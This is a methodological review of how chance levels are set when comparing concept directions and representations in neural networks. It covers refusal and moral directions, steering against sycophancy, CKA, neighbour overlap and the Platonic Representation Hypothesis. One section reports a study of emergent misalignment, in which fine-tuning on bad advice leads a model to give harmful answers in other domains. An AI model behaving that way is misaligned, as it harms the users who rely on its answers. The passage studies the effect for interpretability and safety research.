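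A null this wide can hide a known relationship. As a positive control, Reblitz-Richardson left out each of OLMo's moral directions in turn and measured the length of its projection onto a three-dimensional moral subspace. The lengths were 0.40 to 0.47, below the null's 95th percentile of 0.557. A typical random direction should score about √(3/14.7), or 0.45, so the related directions scored about the same as random ones. At this token, a low projection of the refusal direction is therefore no evidence that it lacks moral content. Low PR does not always hide such a relationship, however. In GPT-OSS the moral directions scored 0.53, above the null's 0.48, so a positive control is more informative than PR alone.

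At tokens within the request, the main problem was a few dominant units. Qwen was the extreme case, with one outlier unit that pushed the 95th percentile of the covariance-matched cosines to 0.995. That percentile was 0.90 in Llama, where one unit holds 32 per cent of the variance, but only 0.26 in OLMo, where no unit holds more than 1.4 per cent. Dividing each unit by its standard deviation raised PR from 1.0 to 39 in Qwen and from 1.5 to 89 in Llama. The typical random cosine should then fall to about 0.16 in Qwen and 0.11 in Llama, low enough for a real relationship to be distinguishable from chance.

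Standardising helps much less when PR is low because of many correlated units rather than one large unit. At OLMo's refusal token, the largest unit holds 0.2 per cent of the variance, and standardising lowered the null's 95th percentile only from 0.557 to 0.52.

The choice of repair can also reverse the conclusion. In one test of whether the refusal direction lies in the moral subspace, refusal scored higher than the control directions after standardising (0.20 against 0.10), but lower when Reblitz-Richardson removed the dominant units instead (0.21 against 0.45 to 0.55). The same reversal appeared in Llama. Neither repair is clearly right, since standardising also removes real differences in variance. Reblitz-Richardson recommends moving such a comparison to another token or prompt format.

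Each of these failures appears in only one or two of the four models, and Reblitz-Richardson has no estimate of how many similar errors the checks missed. The arithmetic behind the Qwen example applies generally, but it is still unknown how often other models and tasks produce such low dimensionality.

### A persona subspace at 657 times the isotropic level

Fine-tuning a language model on bad advice in one area can make it give harmful answers in others, an effect called emergent misalignment. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) looked for a representation in the original model that could explain this spread. Nadaf had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct process the same answer after a prompt describing its writer as reckless and again after one describing the writer as cautious. The differences in activations, from 12 pairs of prompts across 24 layers, gave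 a four-dimensional "persona" subspace for each of four domains: medicine, finance, sports and code.

Across pairs of domains, these subspaces overlapped by 0.513 on average. That is 657 times the isotropic level, which is the average overlap of 4/5,120, or 0.00078, between four-dimensional subspaces drawn evenly from all directions in a 5,120-dimensional space. But the same procedure gave 0.801 for contrasts in writing style, such as formal versus casual, and 0.455 for contrasts in topic, or about 1,025 and 582 times the isotropic level, so such a large multiple is not specific to personas. Random four-dimensional subspaces would also overlap by 0.513 on average if they all lay within the same eight or so dimensions.

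Nadaf tested these differences by pooling the subspaces for two types of contrast and shuffling the labels. The test gave no evidence that personas overlapped more than styles (p = 0.99), but they did overlap more than topics (p = 0.0017). The second p-value is smaller than an exact test allows, because there are only 70 ways to divide eight subspaces into two labelled groups of four, and the exact p-value therefore cannot be below 1/70, or about 0.014.

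Nadaf argues that style scores highest because formal and casual writing differ in much the same way in every domain. On this view, a better test is whether the persona subspace lies inside the style subspace. Nadaf combined the domains into one eight-dimensional subspace for each type of contrast. The persona subspace overlapped the style subspace by 0.182 and the topic subspace by 0.097. Shuffling the labels rarely gave overlaps as low (p = 0.015 and 0.009, respectively), and both p-values are about as small as 70 relabellings allow.

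This is good evidence that the persona subspace differs from the other two. But its overlaps with them, 0.182 and 0.097, are about 117 and 62 times the isotropic level, so even contrasts that Nadaf treats as distinct easily exceed that level. The overlap between personas in different domains is 0.513, roughly three to five times the overlap between persona and the other contrasts. This ratio is approximate because the subspaces differ in size, but it is more informative than the factor of 657.

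Another of Nadaf's comparisons gave a stronger result, even against a stricter null. It used three copies of the same model, which other researchers had fine-tuned on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports. The activation shifts from fine-tuning had a similarity of 0.90, compared with an isotropic level of 0.014 and a level of 0.11 for copies with random weight changes of matched form. However, random weight changes do not show what fine-tuning on harmless text would do, so they cannot separate the effect of bad advice from that of fine-tuning in general.

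Nadaf computed the first training step on several texts and compared each with the change in weights that most favours misaligned answers over aligned ones. The cosine was 0.0192 for insecure code and about 0.000003 for a random direction, a ratio of more than 6,000. But ordinary chat gave a higher cosine, 0.0233, so the comparison with a random direction did not isolate the effect of intent. To do that, Nadaf compared the insecure code with the same code presented as teaching material. The difference was about 7 per cent of the level they shared.

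The choice of null also affects causal experiments. When Nadaf removed the four-dimensional persona subspace from the activations throughout fine-tuning, the rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7 per cent to zero. Removing a random subspace of the same dimension left the rate at 27.5 per cent. But such a random subspace contains on average only 0.08 per cent of the activations' squared length, whatever their covariance, so removing it should have little effect. Nadaf acknowledges that the control does not match the persona subspace's share of the activations. Removing the persona subspace also eliminated the narrow behaviour that the fine-tuning was meant to teach.

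### Text and image directions in one model

Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, studied three models that generate both text and images with the same weights. For each of eight concepts, they computed one direction as a difference of means from pairs of sentences, such as "a teacher is happy" and "a teacher is sad", and another from images edited to show the same contrast. In UniAR, the cosines between the text and image directions were 0.14 to 0.60 for five concepts and near zero for size, distance and left–right position.

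The random baseline was ±0.03, which is about two standard deviations if the directions spread evenly over some 4,000 dimensions. That range may be far too narrow. At UniAR's middle layers, two random activations had a cosine of about 0.75 if both came from text or both from images, and 0.65 if one came from each. A shared mean could cause much of this similarity and would cancel in the concept directions, so we can't tell from these figures how many dimensions the directions effectively use. If the effective dimensionality were 15, the typical random cosine would be 0.26, so a cosine of 0.14 would be ordinary but 0.60 would still be unusual.

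The signs of the cosines depend less on dimensionality as evidence. Unrelated directions are equally likely to have a positive or negative cosine, so if the concepts are independent, all five cosines would be positive by chance one time in 32.

Steering provides more direct evidence of a shared function. Zeng and colleagues added text directions to the activations of image tokens, and image directions to those of text tokens. In UniAR's middle layers, the transferred directions had on average 84 per cent of the native directions' effect on images and 74 per cent on text. Directions with a low cosine can still have a shared effect on the output. In Emu3.5, the cosines between text and image directions were near zero for every concept except colour, yet text directions steered images slightly better than image directions did. Zeng and colleagues attribute this mostly to Emu3.5's weak image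 directions.

### Random directions that retain the concept

*SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) compared three kinds of random direction with a difference of means, computed from 128 pairs of examples, that makes Qwen3-14B less inclined to tell users what they want to hear. The first kind was isotropic, and the second was drawn from the space of the top eight principal components of the activations. The third came from randomly swapping the two examples within pairs before averaging, which flips the sign of each swapped pair's difference. Luo and colleagues scaled every direction to change the model's predictions on neutral text by about the same amount, then measured its effect on the intended behaviour. The real direction had an effect of 4.23.

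| Random directions (320 of each) | Standard deviation of cosine with the real direction | Share with cosine of at least 0.5 | 95th percentile of effect | Draws with a larger effect than the real direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | 0.014 | 0% | 2.35 | 0 |
| Top eight components | 0.338 | 7.8% | 3.84 | 0 |
| Random signs | 0.577 | 25.3% | 4.12 | 4 |

The average effect was significant against the first two nulls, but not against random signs, at the 1 per cent level that Luo and colleagues had fixed in advance. The four random-sign directions that outperformed the real one did well because they were nearly the same direction, each having a cosine of at least 0.80 with it.

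The algebra explains how this happens. Let dᵢ be the difference in activations for pair i and u the unit vector along their average. After the signs are randomised and the result scaled to length one, its cosine with u has a standard deviation of approximately

A = √(average of (dᵢ·u)²) / √(average of ‖dᵢ‖²).

A² is the share of the pairs' squared differences that lies along the average direction. This share does not shrink as the number of pairs grows, and it is largest when the pairs agree. If every pair had the same difference, every random-sign direction would lie along the same line, with a cosine of 1 or −1. A test against this null would therefore be least able to detect the concept when the evidence for it was most consistent. With 128 identical pairs, the random-sign average would typically be only 9 per cent as long as the real one, but scaling it to length one removes this difference.

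The problem also affects cosines between two concepts. Suppose their true cosine is 0.5 and A is 0.6 for the first concept. Randomising the first concept's signs still leaves a typical cosine of about 0.3 with the second, even if nothing else contributes, so the real cosine of 0.5 might fail the test. Rerunning the fitting procedure on shuffled labels guards against many artefacts, but the resulting null distribution can include part of the relationship being tested.

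Luo and colleagues found the same pattern in 21 combinations of model, behaviour and layer, all involving Qwen models. The standard deviation of the cosine was at least 0.44 in every combination. They point out that the p-value remains valid despite retained alignment, provided that either order within a pair is equally likely under the null, but that retained alignment limits which alternatives the test can distinguish. They recommend reporting A and the distribution of cosines alongside the p-value.

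Some effects pass all three nulls. A direction for continuing English text in French passed in both Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, with a version of the random-sign null that balanced the signs within blocks. A direction for making text less toxic passed only in DeepSeek. Neither direction still passed when Luo and colleagues allowed for a slight departure from random signs, so the evidence is not robust.

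### Whether concept directions follow the covariance

A covariance-matched null assumes that unrelated concept directions follow the covariance of the activations. If concepts tend to lie along axes of low variance, the null overstates chance overlap. Suppose ten axes hold 9 per cent of the variance each, and 1,000 others share the remaining 10 per cent equally. The participation ratio is about 12, so the typical cosine under the matched null is 0.28. If concept directions lay only in the space spanned by the 1,000 minor axes, unrelated ones would typically have cosines of about 0.03. A cosine of 0.2 would then be strong evidence of a relationship, but a test against the matched null would not find it significant.

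In *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026) computed directions for 27 concepts, such as male–female and country–capital, in 17 language models. They ordered the axes of a covariance matrix from largest to smallest variance and counted how many, starting from the largest, were needed to capture half of each direction's squared length. On average, those axes held 93 per cent of the total variance for concept directions and 76 per cent for random ones, so the concept directions lay more along low-variance axes. Two Llama models showed almost no difference, and in OLMoE the figure was higher for random directions.

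However, the covariance came from the unembedding matrix, the weights that convert final activations into word scores. A direction can have little variance in those weights but a lot in the activations, and Acharya and colleagues note that the covariance of activations may have a different structure. Their concepts also came from single words shown without context. The study raises the serious possibility that the covariance-matched null is wrong for activations, but does not show that it is.

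Other measurements suggest that some concept directions follow the dominant axes of the activations. *SteerCheck* compared the real direction with random directions drawn from the top eight principal components, and the cosines had a standard deviation of 0.338. If the real direction lay entirely within those components, the standard deviation would be 1/√8, or 0.354. The ratio of the two squared values implies that about 91 per cent of the real direction's squared length lay within those components. Another example is the pair of moral directions in Qwen that nearly coincided because of the model's outlier unit.

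Sampling noise is another reason to match the covariance. Even if a concept lies along minor axes, a difference of means from few examples contains error that follows the covariance of the data, and this error can create overlap along the dominant axes. When examples come in matched pairs, much of the variation they share cancels, so the null should match the covariance of the paired differences, not of all the activations. The random-sign null does this, but it also retains variation along the concept direction.

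Using real directions for other concepts as a baseline avoids having to assume a covariance. Nadaf used style and topic contrasts this way, and Tsatsos tested the safety direction against control labels. The weakness of this method is that the baseline depends on which concepts researchers choose. Style is naturally similar across domains, so it set a very high baseline for personas, while an arbitrary set of unrelated concepts might set a low one.

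### When a narrow shared space is the finding

If refusal and moral judgment both lie within about ten of several thousand dimensions, that is a fact about the network that a test against a covariance-matched null can also miss. Reblitz-Richardson treats the narrowness of the activations at the refusal token as a substantive result. An isotropic null can detect that two directions share a small part of the ambient space, while a covariance-matched null tests whether they agree more than other directions in that part would.

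The low effective dimensionality of the activations affects every direction at the same token, so it is not evidence of a special relationship between any two of them. The participation ratio measures this property once for all pairs. Reporting each pair's overlap as a large multiple of isotropic chance would make this one property look like many separate discoveries.

A cosine of 0.32 matters to someone who wants to change one behaviour without disturbing another, even if the overlap arose by chance. Moving the activations one unit along a refusal direction changes the projection onto a judgment direction by the cosine between the two directions, whether or not that cosine exceeds a null. Luo and colleagues observed a similar dependence in the model's behaviour. Among the random-sign directions, the cosine with the real direction had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the size of the effect.

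## Whole-space comparisons of trained networks

Claims that separately trained networks come to represent the world in the same way rest mostly on similarity scores computed over shared inputs. These scores don't require the networks to share a coordinate system, so researchers can compare a language model with an image model. But the comparisons are observational, and more capable networks also tend to be wider and deeper, so a score that rises with capability may reflect either greater agreement between the networks or a higher chance level.

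### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that neural networks trained on different data, with different objectives and in different modalities, are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality in their representation spaces". In their view, images and texts are projections of the same world, so a network that models either well enough will come to model the events that produced both. They expect scale to drive convergence because fewer representations can solve all the tasks as the number of tasks grows, and because larger networks are more likely to find the best one. They acknowledge that photographs and captions carry different information, which may limit how far networks can converge.

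"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compares 78 image models, mainly by mutual nearest-neighbour overlap, the share of nearest neighbours that two networks have in common. Models that did well on a range of visual tasks were more similar to one another than weaker models were. Strong models could also be similar because they share training methods or data, so this result alone does not show that competence causes convergence.

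The comparison across modalities used 1,024 Wikipedia images and their captions. An image model processed each picture, a language model processed its caption, and the overlap measured whether the two models gave matching items the same nearest neighbours (k = 10). Overlap with image models increased roughly linearly with the language model's performance. It was higher for CLIP models, which learn from captioned images, and fell when those models were fine-tuned to classify images. The highest scores were only about 0.16 out of 1, and Huh and colleagues left open whether that is strong alignment.

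### The chance level of neighbour overlap

If two networks are unrelated, an input's k nearest neighbours in the second network are equally likely to be any k of the other n − 1 inputs. Each of the input's k nearest neighbours in the first network therefore has a probability of k/(n − 1) of also being a neighbour in the second, so the chance level, which is the expected fraction of neighbours shared, is k/(n − 1).

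Shuffling the pairing between any two fixed representations gives an average overlap of exactly k/(n − 1), whatever their participation ratios (PR), because each network always contributes k neighbours per input. The overlap varies little around this average, with a standard deviation of about 0.001 if the inputs were independent. A score of 0.16 is therefore far above the chance level of 0.01.

Such a score can still come from broad similarities. Suppose the 1,024 inputs fell into 16 categories of 64, such as maps, portraits and buildings. If both networks chose all of an input's neighbours from its own category but agreed only by chance within it, the expected overlap would be 10/63, or 0.16. The observed score could reflect detailed agreement about a few inputs or coarse agreement about all of them. Shuffling the pairing only within categories would distinguish the two, because the shuffle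 would preserve only coarse agreement.

High-dimensional data often contain hubs, inputs that are near neighbours of unusually many others. An input appears in k neighbour lists on average. If this count has a standard deviation of 2k across inputs and the same inputs are hubs in both networks, the expected overlap is about 5k/(n − 1), or 0.05 here, even without any further agreement. This overlap is also generic, but an ordinary permutation null does not remove it because shuffling breaks the match between the hubs.

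The number of inputs matters for a similar reason. With ten times as many inputs, each of the 16 categories would hold 640, and agreement on categories alone would give an overlap of only 0.016. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) tested the hypothesis at larger scale in *Back into Plato's Cave*. According to Shang and colleagues, alignment between modalities degraded substantially in that test, and Koepke, Zverev and colleagues concluded that networks do not converge on a shared model of reality. Raw overlap would fall with scale even if networks agreed only on categories, so the fall is evidence against detailed agreement but not against all agreement.

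### What calibration leaves of the trend

Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison of image and language models with the permutation calibration described earlier, which corrects for chance and for the search over layers. They paired 12 language models from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families with 17 image models, giving 204 pairs. The inputs were again 1,024 Wikipedia images and captions, and the layers had between 0.19 and 8 times as many units as inputs. For each pair of models, they took the highest score over all pairs of layers, then correlated these scores with the language models' capability ranking.

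| Score | Correlation with capability before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes (48 pairs) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Neighbour overlap kept its trend because its chance level is very low and the same for every pair of models. Linear CKA's correlation fell by about half, to 0.45, which is hard to interpret because the 204 pairs involve only 12 language models from three families. With 12 independent models, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.58 to be significant at the 5 per cent level. The choice of image models also matters. On the 48 pairs that involve the DINOv2 image models, the RV coefficient, identical to linear CKA for centred data, fell from 0.92 to 0.31.

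Width alone does not explain the results for debiased CKA. Debiased CKA leaves out the diagonal terms that inflate ordinary CKA in wide networks, and in simulations it agreed closely with calibrated CKA. In the trained networks, however, it still had a correlation of 0.65 with capability, which calibration removed, so something other than the diagonal terms must have contributed to the trend. The search over layers is one candidate, but the published correlations do not isolate its effect.

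Correlations also don't measure the size of a change. A score that rises steadily from 0.20 to 0.21 can correlate perfectly with capability. Gröger and colleagues found a strong raw correlation for CKA, but Shang and colleagues point out that Huh and colleagues had seen only a very weak trend in that score. A steady but small rise may explain both findings. The original argument relied mainly on neighbour overlap, which survives the reanalysis.

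Gröger and colleagues propose an "Aristotelian" refinement of the Platonic hypothesis, in which networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods but not on a shared global geometry. They found the same contrast between neighbour overlap and CKA when comparing language models with video models, although the small video models showed little increase in overlap.

All 204 of their pairs scored significantly above chance on global similarity (CKA) as well as on neighbour overlap, most of them with the lowest p-value that 500 shuffles allow. But they found little evidence that global similarity grows with capability. They also caution that the absence of a trend in calibrated scores does not prove the absence of convergence, because similarity has no true scale against which to check those scores.

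### Which inputs are close, and how close they are

Neighbour overlap is local and uses only which inputs are neighbours, while CKA covers all pairs of inputs and uses their numerical similarities. To find out which of these differences matters, Gröger and colleagues tried a version of CKA that replaces the dot product of two inputs' representations with exp(−distance²/2σ²), so that a small σ gives weight only to close pairs. At σ = 0.1, most model pairs were no more similar than expected by chance. The team inferred that networks agree on which inputs are close but not on how close they are.

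This test may have had little to detect. At σ = 0.1, two inputs at a distance of 1 get a similarity of exp(−50), which is practically zero. Unless many inputs are much closer than that, each network's similarity matrix is nearly the identity matrix and contains almost no information about distances. The raw scores were close to 1, as expected if the matrices were nearly identity matrices.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) separated the two differences more directly, using the same 204 pairs and calibration. Its global counterpart to neighbour overlap is the share of links that two networks' minimum spanning trees have in common. A minimum spanning tree is the set of n − 1 links that connects all n inputs with the smallest total length. A shuffled pairing would give an average share of 2/n, or 0.002, because each tree contains n −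 1 of the n(n − 1)/2 possible links.

All 204 model pairs shared significantly more links than expected by chance, and the proportion shared generally rose with capability. You et al. conclude that convergence is not confined to local neighbourhoods. But the tree is a weak test of global structure, because it always includes the link from each input to its single nearest neighbour. These links make up at least 512 of the tree's 1,023, even if all nearest neighbours are mutual. This helps explain why the tree scores and neighbour overlap had a rank correlation of 0.968 across the model pairs. The result shows that agreement extends to some links beyond the closest ones, but two networks could share many of these links and still arrange distant groups of inputs differently.

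To test agreement on distances, You and colleagues kept the shared neighbours and links but weighted each by

w = exp(−|log Dx − log Dy| / τ),

where Dx and Dy are the distances in the two networks, each divided by that network's 90th percentile. A small τ penalises even slight differences. At τ = 0.1, for example, a 10 per cent difference in distance reduces the weight to 0.39. The calibrated neighbour score fell to 86 per cent of its unweighted value at τ = 1, to 39 per cent at τ = 0.1 and to 6 per cent at τ = 0.01. The tree score fell slightly more at each step, to 83, 35 and 5.5 per cent.

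These percentages fall sharply partly because the weights are strict. Shared neighbours whose distances differ by about 17 per cent on average would give nearly the same figures (86, 37 and 6 per cent) if the log differences followed an exponential distribution. Agreement within 17 per cent is not necessarily evidence that the networks are similar. In a representation with a PR of 50, the distances between random pairs of inputs vary by only about 10 per cent around their mean, so unrelated networks with such representations would agree about that closely.

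You et al. accept that stricter weights must lower the score, and they rely more on the finding that the trend with capability weakened. It weakened at both scales, with another distance measure, and across 143 pairs of video and language models. However, fewer links count under stricter weights, which adds noise, and noise alone can weaken a rank correlation. Noise can also explain why only 40 per cent of pairs remained significant for the tree at τ = 0.0001, compared with 90 per cent for neighbour overlap, because the tree has 1,023 links while the neighbour lists have 10,240 entries.

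The permutation null cannot show whether networks agree on distances, because shuffling the inputs destroys both the shared neighbours and their distances. A weighted score can therefore beat chance simply because the networks share many neighbours. A stricter null would keep the shared neighbours and shuffle the distances among them. So far, the evidence that networks increasingly agree on which inputs are neighbours is much stronger than the evidence on whether they agree on distances.

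### Agreement on the step from one input to another

Shang and colleagues come closest to defending global convergence. They fitted a map on 10,000 matched items and used it to compare displacements, the steps from one input to another, in 44 networks. For held-out individual images and captions, the mean cosine between matching displacements was 0.73 for pairs of language models, 0.45 for pairs of image models and 0.31 for mixed pairs. The mixed-pair result did not require an image model trained on captions. The cosine was 0.306 between Llama-3-8B and DINO, which learns from images alone, and 0.311 between Llama-3-8B and CLIP, which also learns from captions.

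Chance can't explain these averages. A single random cosine in the 500 whitened dimensions typically has a size of about 0.045, but positive and negative values cancel in the average. Low effective dimensionality would make individual cosines vary more without raising their average.

Although Shang and colleagues present displacements as an alternative to existing scores, their measure is closely related to canonical correlation analysis (CCA). After whitening, the singular values of the matrix that relates the two networks are the canonical correlations, and the best rotation lines up the corresponding pairs of axes. The expected cosine between matching displacements is then approximately

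(ρ₁ + ρ₂ + ... + ρ_d) / d,

the average canonical correlation over the d components kept. This is the SVCCA score, evaluated on new inputs. In a simulation with known correlations between 0.1 and 0.9, their procedure recovered the correlations with an average error of −0.004.

The same algebra affects their claim that networks share the directions between inputs more than the positions of inputs. They added each network's own mean back to its activations before comparing positions. These means cancel in displacements but lower the cosine between positions, which was 0.36 for language models. Without the means, the expected cosine would be about the same for positions as for displacements. The gap therefore comes from the different means and is not evidence that displacements contain structure that positions lack.

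The average displacement cosine was also lower when more components were kept. For image models it was 0.69 with 20 components and 0.45 with 500, and for mixed pairs it was 0.43 and 0.31. The chance average is zero in every case, so the higher values with 20 components probably mean that networks agree more on their leading components than on minor ones. Scores from studies that keep different numbers of components are not directly comparable.

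Like Shang and colleagues, Gröger and colleagues found global similarity in every pair, so the two studies largely agree that it exists. They disagree about whether it grows with model size. Shang and colleagues report that displacement similarity is higher in larger models, and width cannot inflate this trend because they reduced every network to the same number of components. Gröger and colleagues found no such trend in calibrated SVCCA, which they tested only on pairs involving DINOv2. The studies also used different images and models, so it is unclear which difference explains the disagreement. Applying both methods to the same networks would help settle this, particularly since Shang and colleagues tested neither neighbour overlap nor CKA.

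Shared training data could also produce some of the agreement. Most of the language models were trained on overlapping web text, and Shang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully separate the effect of sharing data from the effect of learning about the same world. This problem is smaller for mixed pairs, which were trained on different kinds of data, and those pairs had the lowest similarity.

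*Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) extends the hypothesis to models trained to predict how an environment changes. It proposes that sufficiently capable models of the same environment converge on one representation, and it reports supporting evidence along with limits set by the models' architecture.

### When one component dominates CKA

Chance inflates CKA when effective dimensionality is high compared with the number of inputs. At the other extreme, when almost all the variance lies along one axis, chance CKA is close to zero but the score depends on a single component. Let λᵢ be the variance along axis i of the first network, and let uᵢ be the pattern of the inputs' coordinates on that axis, scaled to length one. With μⱼ and wⱼ for the second network, linear CKA becomes

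CKA = Σᵢⱼ λᵢμⱼ(uᵢ·wⱼ)² / √(Σλᵢ² · Σμⱼ²).

If λ₁ and μ₁ are much larger than the rest, every other term is negligible and

CKA ≈ (u₁·w₁)²,

the squared cosine between the first components.

A single axis can dominate CKA with only half the variance, because CKA squares the variances. Suppose two networks both have the earlier spectrum, in which one axis has half the variance and 999 others share the rest equally. If the networks match perfectly on the large axis and on nothing else, their CKA is 0.999. If they match on all 999 small axes but have unrelated large ones, it is about 0.002 over 1,000 inputs. Debiasing and permutation would not correct the first score, since the average chance level is only about 0.004.

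Gröger and colleagues argue that global convergence implies local convergence. This is true if the two geometries match completely, but a high CKA does not guarantee that they do. In the example above, CKA is 0.999, yet the 999 axes on which the networks disagree still account for half the average squared distance between inputs, so the networks could give most inputs different neighbours.

In *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020), Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith compared layers within image-recognition networks. They found that networks with a large capacity relative to their training set contained long runs of layers with very high CKA between them, a pattern they called the block structure. In these layers, the first principal component explained much of the variance and passed from layer to layer largely unchanged.

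Their follow-up study, *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (2022), traced the component to a small group of images that produced very large activations. These images shared a simple property, such as background colour. Retraining a network from different random starting weights could change both the images and the property they shared.

The similarity within a block is far above chance, but it is generic overlap produced by a few unusual images. When two networks are compared, CKA will be high if the same images dominate both, even if the networks represent most other images differently, and low if different images dominate, even if they represent the rest similarly. A trend in CKA across model sizes could therefore reflect changes in which images dominate.

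Similar conditions occur in language models. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, has an outlier unit, so a CKA computed from its activations within the request would mostly measure whether the other network has a component that follows that unit. Recomputing the score without the first component, or without the inputs that have the largest activations, shows how much the score depends on that component or those inputs.

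### Similarity inherited from the inputs

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that the alignment cited as evidence for the Platonic hypothesis may partly reflect random or spurious correlations. Permutation tests address the random correlations, but not similarity between networks that comes from the inputs. For example, two pictures with nearly identical pixels get similar activations in almost any network.

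Cui, Kumar and colleagues, in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022), proposed removing this part by regression. They compute a table of similarities K₀ from the raw inputs, such as the pixels, alongside the tables K₁ and K₂ from the two networks. They fit each network's table as a multiple of K₀, subtract the fitted part, and compare what remains:

K₁ − α₁K₀ and K₂ − α₂K₀.

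When the tables are centred and α is the least-squares coefficient, the result is a partial correlation. If c₁₂ is the CKA between the networks, and c₁₀ and c₂₀ are their CKAs with the inputs, the adjusted score is

(c₁₂ − c₁₀c₂₀) / √[(1 − c₁₀²)(1 − c₂₀²)].

If each network has a CKA of 0.95 with the inputs, a CKA of 0.90 between the networks gives an adjusted score of about −0.03, so the inputs account for all of the similarity. A CKA of 0.95 between the networks gives 0.49. Cui and colleagues found that the adjustment corrected the high similarity scores that ordinary CKA gave to networks with random weights.

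The regression removes only the part of each table that is proportional to K₀. If the networks inherit a nonlinear function of the pixel similarities, some of that function will remain. The adjustment also isn't designed to correct for chance. When the PR is high compared with the number of inputs, large diagonal terms can remain in both tables and inflate the adjusted score. Researchers would need to calibrate the adjusted score too, repeating the regression in every shuffled run.

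Comparing an image model with a language model is also harder because pictures and captions have no common raw form. One could use a separate table for each, built from pixels for the images and word counts for the captions. But similar things often look alike and have similar descriptions, and under the Platonic hypothesis this is how networks learn about a common world. Removing everything visible in the raw inputs could therefore remove part of the convergence the hypothesis predicts. If the adjusted score were still positive, we could conclude that the networks share structure beyond simple resemblance. A score near zero would leave the hypothesis undecided.

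Untrained networks are another check for inherited similarity, because they process the same inputs without having learned anything. They scored near zero in the displacement comparisons of Shang and colleagues, which suggests that the agreement between trained networks does not come from the raw inputs or the architecture. It could still come from simple properties that networks learn to emphasise during training, such as the background colours in the block-structure study.

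## Directions carried from one network to another by a fitted map

To test whether two networks share a concept, researchers can take a direction for it from one network (the source) and use a fitted map to carry it into the other (the target). They then use the mapped direction to classify the target's inputs, or add it to the target's activations to steer behaviour. If the target responds as it does to its own direction for the concept, the networks may share something specific. But researchers have to estimate the map from data, and a bad map can produce a good match for reasons unrelated to the concept.

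### Ridge regression and orthogonal Procrustes

Let X and Y again be the centred activations of the source and the target on n anchors. Ridge regression chooses the matrix W that minimises

‖XW − Y‖² + λ‖W‖²,

where λ is now the penalty on large weights. The solution is easiest to follow one source axis at a time. Let the row vector p be a principal axis of X, and let s be the sum of the anchors' squared coordinates along it. Then

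pW = (Xpᵀ)ᵀY / (s + λ).

The regression maps each axis by multiplying every anchor's target activations by that anchor's source coordinate on that axis, adding up the products and dividing by s + λ. A concept direction u is a weighted sum of these axes, so uW is the same weighted sum of their images.

If λ is tiny, the divisor is also tiny for any axis along which the anchors barely vary, and dividing by it magnifies any error in the sum. If λ is much larger than every s, the divisors are nearly equal and W is close to XᵀY/λ. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026) uses this limit to relate ridge to orthogonal Procrustes, which starts from the same matrix, XᵀY, but replaces all its singular values with 1. Procrustes therefore preserves length along every matched axis, whereas ridge can stretch some axes and shrink others.

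### Too few anchors

Ridge maps a source direction p to pW, a weighted sum of the anchors' centred target activations, so with n anchors W has rank at most n − 1. XᵀY has the same limit, so the anchors don't determine the Procrustes rotation on the remaining axes, and software that returns a full rotation fills them in arbitrarily. Ridge also discards any part of a source direction that is perpendicular to all the anchors' activations. With 115 anchors in a layer of 1,536 units, that is on average 93 per cent of the squared length of a uniformly random direction. A concept direction loses less if it lies where the anchors' activations vary.

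Because regression without a penalty can fit a small set of anchors perfectly, the comparison is worthless if the concept directions come from the same anchors. A difference of means is a weighted sum of activations, u = cᵀX, where c has positive entries for one class and negative entries for the other. If XW = Y, then

uW = cᵀXW = cᵀY,

which is the target's own difference of means. The cosine between the mapped and native directions is exactly 1, even if Y consists of random numbers.

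A related experiment shows the damage from fitting a map with few anchors. In *Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training*, Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues (2026) carried the weight changes from fine-tuning, rather than directions, from one image model to a wider one. With one batch of anchors, unpenalised least squares lowered the target's average accuracy on eight datasets by 16.4 percentage points, while Procrustes raised it by 5.8. With five batches, the drop under least squares shrank to 2.0 points. A random update carried the same way raised accuracy by only 0.4 points with one batch, so the gain under Procrustes depended on what the update contained.

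### Collapse onto the target's dominant axes

More anchors reduce the noise, but the axes along which the target varies most can still dominate W, because the squared error depends mostly on them. When they do, W maps most source directions close to them.

The chance level under a given map follows from a short calculation. Let u be a random unit vector in a source of d units, with every direction equally likely, and let v be a fixed unit direction in the target, written as a column. The dot product of the mapped direction with v is uWv, the dot product of u with the vector Wv, so its mean square is |Wv|²/d. The mean squared length of uW is ‖W‖²/d. Dividing one by the other gives

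typical cos² ≈ |Wv|² / ‖W‖².

Suppose both networks have two units, and W sends the first source axis to (5, 1) and the second to (5, −1). The source axes are perpendicular, but their images have a cosine of 24/26, or 0.92. For the target direction v = (1, 0), the vector Wv is (5, 5), so the formula gives 50/52, or 0.96. For v = (0, 1), it gives 0.04. Because the formula is a ratio of averages, it overstates the level for a dominant axis. The exact mean squared cosine with (1, 0), for a source direction chosen at random, is 0.83, which corresponds to a typical cosine of 0.91.

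The chance levels add up to 1 over any full set of perpendicular target axes, so collapse raises the chance level for some target directions and lowers it for others. A concept whose native direction lies along a dominant axis is most likely to show a false match.

If the source directions instead follow the covariance of the source activations, the chance level is the share of the variance of the predicted activations XW that lies along v. In a target like Qwen2.5-7B, one unit holds 59 per cent of the variance. If the map predicts every axis equally well, the formula gives a chance cosine with that unit of 0.77, the square root of 0.59. An exact calculation gives a typical value of about 0.63 if the rest of the variance is widely spread.

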